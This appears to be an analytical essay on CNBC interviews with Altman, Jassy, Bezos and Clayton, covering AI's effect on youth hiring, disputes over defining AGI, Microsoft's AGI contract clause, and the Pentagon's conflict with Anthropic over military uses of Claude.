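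Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were 89 at the end in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the less exposed ones. The study's main result is that 19% difference. Almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI has destroyed 19% of young people's jobs.

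Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment in the sample grew by 6% across all ages, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment among young workers declined mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for differences in education between occupations, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. But the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the study does not show how much.

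France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of 8 October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covered more than 1,500 occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

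Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms, because departures fell along with hiring. A firm of 100 people that used to lose and replace ten a year might now lose and replace six. It still employs 100 people and has laid nobody off, but it hires four fewer people each year.

The Canadian evidence is more reassuring about AI, if not about young people's prospects. In the Statistics Canada study *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. They could not separate the effect of AI from the post-pandemic recovery, rapid population changes and trade disputes with the United States. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports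 that Statistics Canada found little to suggest that AI had caused the fall in hiring of young people.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, although workers in those occupations were no more likely than others to lose or leave a job. The bank measured the change from 2019, so some of it may have come before ChatGPT.

Bezos gave no date for his forecast, so none of these studies can refute it. They do suggest that Sorkin's questions about layoffs missed the area where AI has most likely had an effect so far, which is the hiring of graduates. Companies do not usually announce that they are hiring fewer graduates, as they do with layoffs. Graduates who are not hired also miss the years of practice that make experienced workers valuable. If AI cannot replace that experience by the time today's senior staff retire,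 employers could face a shortage of skilled people, though for a very different reason from the one Bezos gave.

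## Questions about safety, AGI and regulation

How soon AI could replace experienced workers depends partly on how close the labs are to AGI. Lab leaders disagree about that, and Altman has given several different answers.

### Altman on whether AGI means anything

Altman's best-known answer on Squawk Box came in August 2025, the day after OpenAI released GPT-5. An anchor asked whether GPT-5 brought the world closer to AGI, and Altman replied that AGI was "not a super useful term". CNBC's article about the interview does not name the anchor, so the question may not have been Sorkin's.

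Altman's reason was that companies and individuals define AGI differently. Under one definition, AGI would do a large share of the world's work, but he said the nature of work keeps changing. Suppose the economy has 100 tasks and an AI can do 60 of them, so it passes a test set at half of all work. If people then take up 60 new tasks that the AI cannot do, it can do only 37.5% of the 160 tasks and fails the test. Altman preferred to talk about the steady growth in what models can do. In November 2024 he had already said that OpenAI tracked levels of progress because a yes-or-no test was becoming too coarse.

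Yet he said GPT-5 fell short of his own definition of AGI because it could not keep learning by itself.

The remark got a mixed reception. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) contrasted it with Altman's January statement that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. GPT-5 had since disappointed many people who expected a breakthrough. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, called the change of tone "very healthy" because markets reward results. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, thought Altman was trying to avoid regulation and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that systems smarter than any human would be dangerous whatever people called them.

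Tegmark was guessing at Altman's motive, and Altman was right that the definitions conflict. But his claim that the question "doesn't really matter" does not follow from that. The law sets an age of adulthood because so much depends on it, even though nobody can say exactly when a child becomes an adult. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told CNBC that AI companies should have to measure new products against globally agreed standards. That would address the vagueness without dismissing the question.

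### Why investors care about an AGI clause

OpenAI could not drop the term "AGI" so easily from its contract with Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion. Goldman wrote in August 2025 that, under the contract, Microsoft would lose some of its access to OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's nonprofit board declared that the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause.

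Suppose a contract with such a clause is worth $10 billion a year for eight years, or $80 billion in all. If AGI arrives after three years and ends the contract, the investor gets only $30 billion. The contract is worth $75 billion on average if there is a 10% chance of that happening, and $55 billion if the chance is 50%. The nearer AGI seems, the less an investor should pay for such a contract. The example probably understates the loss, because the investor would miss the years in which the technology was most valuable.

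The investor also has to worry that OpenAI's board could declare AGI, because OpenAI stood to gain from doing so. A vague definition makes it easier to declare AGI early, and Windows Central mentioned a report that OpenAI might do this because of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer.

Sorkin's last questions on 27 February 2026, about AGI terms in OpenAI's contracts, were useful to investors. Altman answered them more clearly than the question about timing a minute earlier, when he had declined to give a timeline and repeated that people define AGI in different ways. He confirmed the Microsoft clause and explained that new deals had none because "we think it's like a near term thing now", though he still gave no date. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman had previously gone further, saying that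 the world was already beginning to slip past AGI towards superintelligence.

The clause also mattered for safety, which did not come up in the interview. OpenAI's founding mission was to develop AGI for everyone's benefit, and the clause let its nonprofit board limit what a commercial partner received. Without such terms, OpenAI is easier to finance, but the board has one less way to hold back a powerful system. Sorkin did not ask what would replace the clause.

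### Hassabis on what is missing

Sorkin discussed the evolution of AGI with Hassabis at Davos in January, according to Squawk Pod. At other events that week, Hassabis was more cautious than Altman. Kahn reports that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI and gave it a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. He also gave a range of five to ten years. The two forecasts are consistent only if "within the decade" meant within ten years, not by 2030.

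Hassabis thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. He wanted systems that could learn from a few examples, keep learning after training, remember for longer, and reason and plan better. Altman had also found that GPT-5 lacked continuous learning.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how AGI is defined. Hassabis defined it as a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. OpenAI's charter requires only an autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that did accounting, programming and legal work better than people, but could not come up with an important new scientific theory, might meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's.

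For investors, the missing breakthroughs matter more than the label, because if Hassabis was right, companies could not reach AGI just by building more data centres. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta to start his own AI company, went further at Davos. He said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never reach human-level intelligence, and that the whole industry was "digging the same trench". LeCun had a commercial reason to say this, since his company is developing an alternative.

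### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The safety question with the most immediate consequences in the February interview was about military use. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US military but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei (2026) described both restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Department of Defense). He did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently, but said current AI was too unreliable for them.

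The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials gave the company until 27 February to agree. They threatened that if it refused, they would invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence, or declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the risk label treated Claude as a danger to national security and invoking the Act treated it as essential.

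Sorkin interviewed Altman on the morning of the deadline and asked him what he thought. Altman said the Pentagon needed AI companies as partners but should not be threatening them with the DPA. He thought companies should work with the Pentagon if it respected the law and a few "red lines", which he believed OpenAI shared with Anthropic. He said that despite their differences, he mostly trusted Anthropic and thought it really cared about safety.

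Altman's answer was unusually generous toward a competitor, but he did not say whether OpenAI was seeking its own Pentagon deal. Sorkin did not ask, and his next question was about how long OpenAI's new money would last. He did not ask Jassy about the dispute, although Amazon owned part of Anthropic and sold its models to other companies.

Later that day the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also says OpenAI had told the government not to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked it to offer every lab the same terms. Up to this point, OpenAI's conduct matched what Altman had told Sorkin.

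The contract's wording is weaker than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bans the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a ban that did not depend on the government's own rules.

The original contract banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing law. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* objected that existing law allows a great deal of surveillance. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, told Congress in 2021 that it bought smartphone location data in bulk and did not think it needed a warrant. An AI could combine such data into a detailed record of a person's life. According to Transformer, the use of bought data was the main obstacle in Anthropic's talks.

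OpenAI and the Pentagon changed the contract on 2 March. The new text forbids deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially bought personal data. The Pentagon also said its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. These changes address much of Transformer's objection, though the ban covers only intentional surveillance. The sentence about weapons stayed the same.

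OpenAI also relies on technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and its staff with security clearance help oversee the work. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not allow. It also says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules.

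These controls may work, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof that the contract protected its red lines. Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts expert quoted by Transformer, asked which provision would take precedence if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use. The published extracts do not settle that question, and a conflict of this kind ended Anthropic's talks.

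Anthropic took the government to court, and on 27 August a federal judge struck down the blacklisting (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). But the Pentagon had also designated the company under a different rule, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed.

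On air, Altman had criticised only the threat to use the DPA. The Pentagon carried out the other one.

### Bezos and Clayton on rules

Bezos predicted that basic goods would get cheaper, provided governments did not "hamstring it with regulation too early". He did not say, and Sorkin did not ask, which rules he meant or when regulation would no longer be too early.

Earlier in the interview, according to CNBC's transcript, Bezos said there was a right amount of regulation, and that too much could stop the goose from laying golden eggs. His main examples of harmful rules were zoning and slow building permits. But officials have much more experience of what can go wrong with a house than with a new AI model. If they write a rule before anyone understands a danger, they may forbid the wrong thing, but if they wait, they may act too late. Waiting is sensible when mistakes are easy to fix, and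 much riskier when the harm can't be undone. Bezos also had a business interest in light regulation, since he helps run an AI company, Prometheus.

Hassabis has argued for rules on the grounds that competition discourages caution, a problem that Bezos's warning does not address. In a conversation published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and called for "smart regulation" that could keep up with the technology. Suppose two labs each want to spend six more months testing a model. If only one does, it may lose customers to the other, so both release early. A rule that makes both wait removes that risk, although it works less well if competitors in other countries can ignore it.

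Clayton, the director of national intelligence, appeared with Sorkin and his colleagues on 30 September. Kernen raised the report that Clayton might become AI czar, and Clayton said the work would fall within his existing job of "protecting the American people". Gilmour reports that Clayton kept calling AI "superintelligence", the name Trump had picked with the help of an online poll.

The new name can cause confusion because researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more able than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. When Clayton spoke of "leading in superintelligence", he could have meant selling more of today's chatbots or being the first to build AI of that kind. A government might reasonably want the first without wanting the second. Sorkin made fun of the word with a joke about OpenAI's name, but Clayton told him to ask the company and did not say what he himself meant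 by "superintelligence".

### How many questions were about safety

The table counts Sorkin's questions in the full transcripts of two interviews, one with Altman and Jassy and one with Bezos. A run of short remarks on one point, such as the exchange about layoffs at Amazon, Meta and Block, counts as a single question, and the parts of the Bezos interview that were not about AI are left out.

| Subject | Altman and Jassy, 27 February | Bezos, 20 May |
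|---|---|---|
| The deal, valuations, AI spending or a bubble | 13 | 3 |
| Jobs | 1 | 6 |
| Military use | 1 | 0 |
| AGI | 2 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 |

Both AGI questions in February were about the terms of deals, though one was also about how far away AGI was. Another person might sort a few of the questions differently, but the overall pattern would be the same. Two interviews are too few to judge Sorkin's questions about AI as a whole. The first took place on the morning of a huge investment, and much of the second was about taxes, The Washington Post and space.

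When Sorkin said that some people were very fearful about AI, Bezos called them "dead wrong". Sorkin promised to come back to it and asked about President Trump. When they returned to people's fears, they talked about jobs, and Sorkin never asked whether Bezos also dismissed the fear that people could lose control of AI.

A business programme has good reasons to leave such questions to others. Before the market opens, its viewers want to know what a company is worth, and a guest's guess about the chance of a disaster gives them little they can use or check. Interviews last only a few minutes, so a question about extinction may leave no time for one about revenue.

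Safety also affects what companies are worth. Anthropic lost access to military work because it refused to allow two uses of Claude, and OpenAI won a contract the same day. Investors would find it harder to protect themselves against a larger disaster. Owning shares in ten companies protects an investor if one fails, but does not help much if an accident damages all ten. Many of the people harmed would own no shares, so share prices would not fully reflect the risk.

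The case for asking is stronger, provided the questions are specific. Sorkin could ask who at OpenAI has the power to stop a release, whether they have ever used it, and what the company would do if a competitor refused to wait. A chief executive can answer those questions without predicting the future, and reporters can check the answers later. Altman's statement that AGI was near gave Sorkin a natural place to start, but he replied "Fair enough" and congratulated his guests on the deal.
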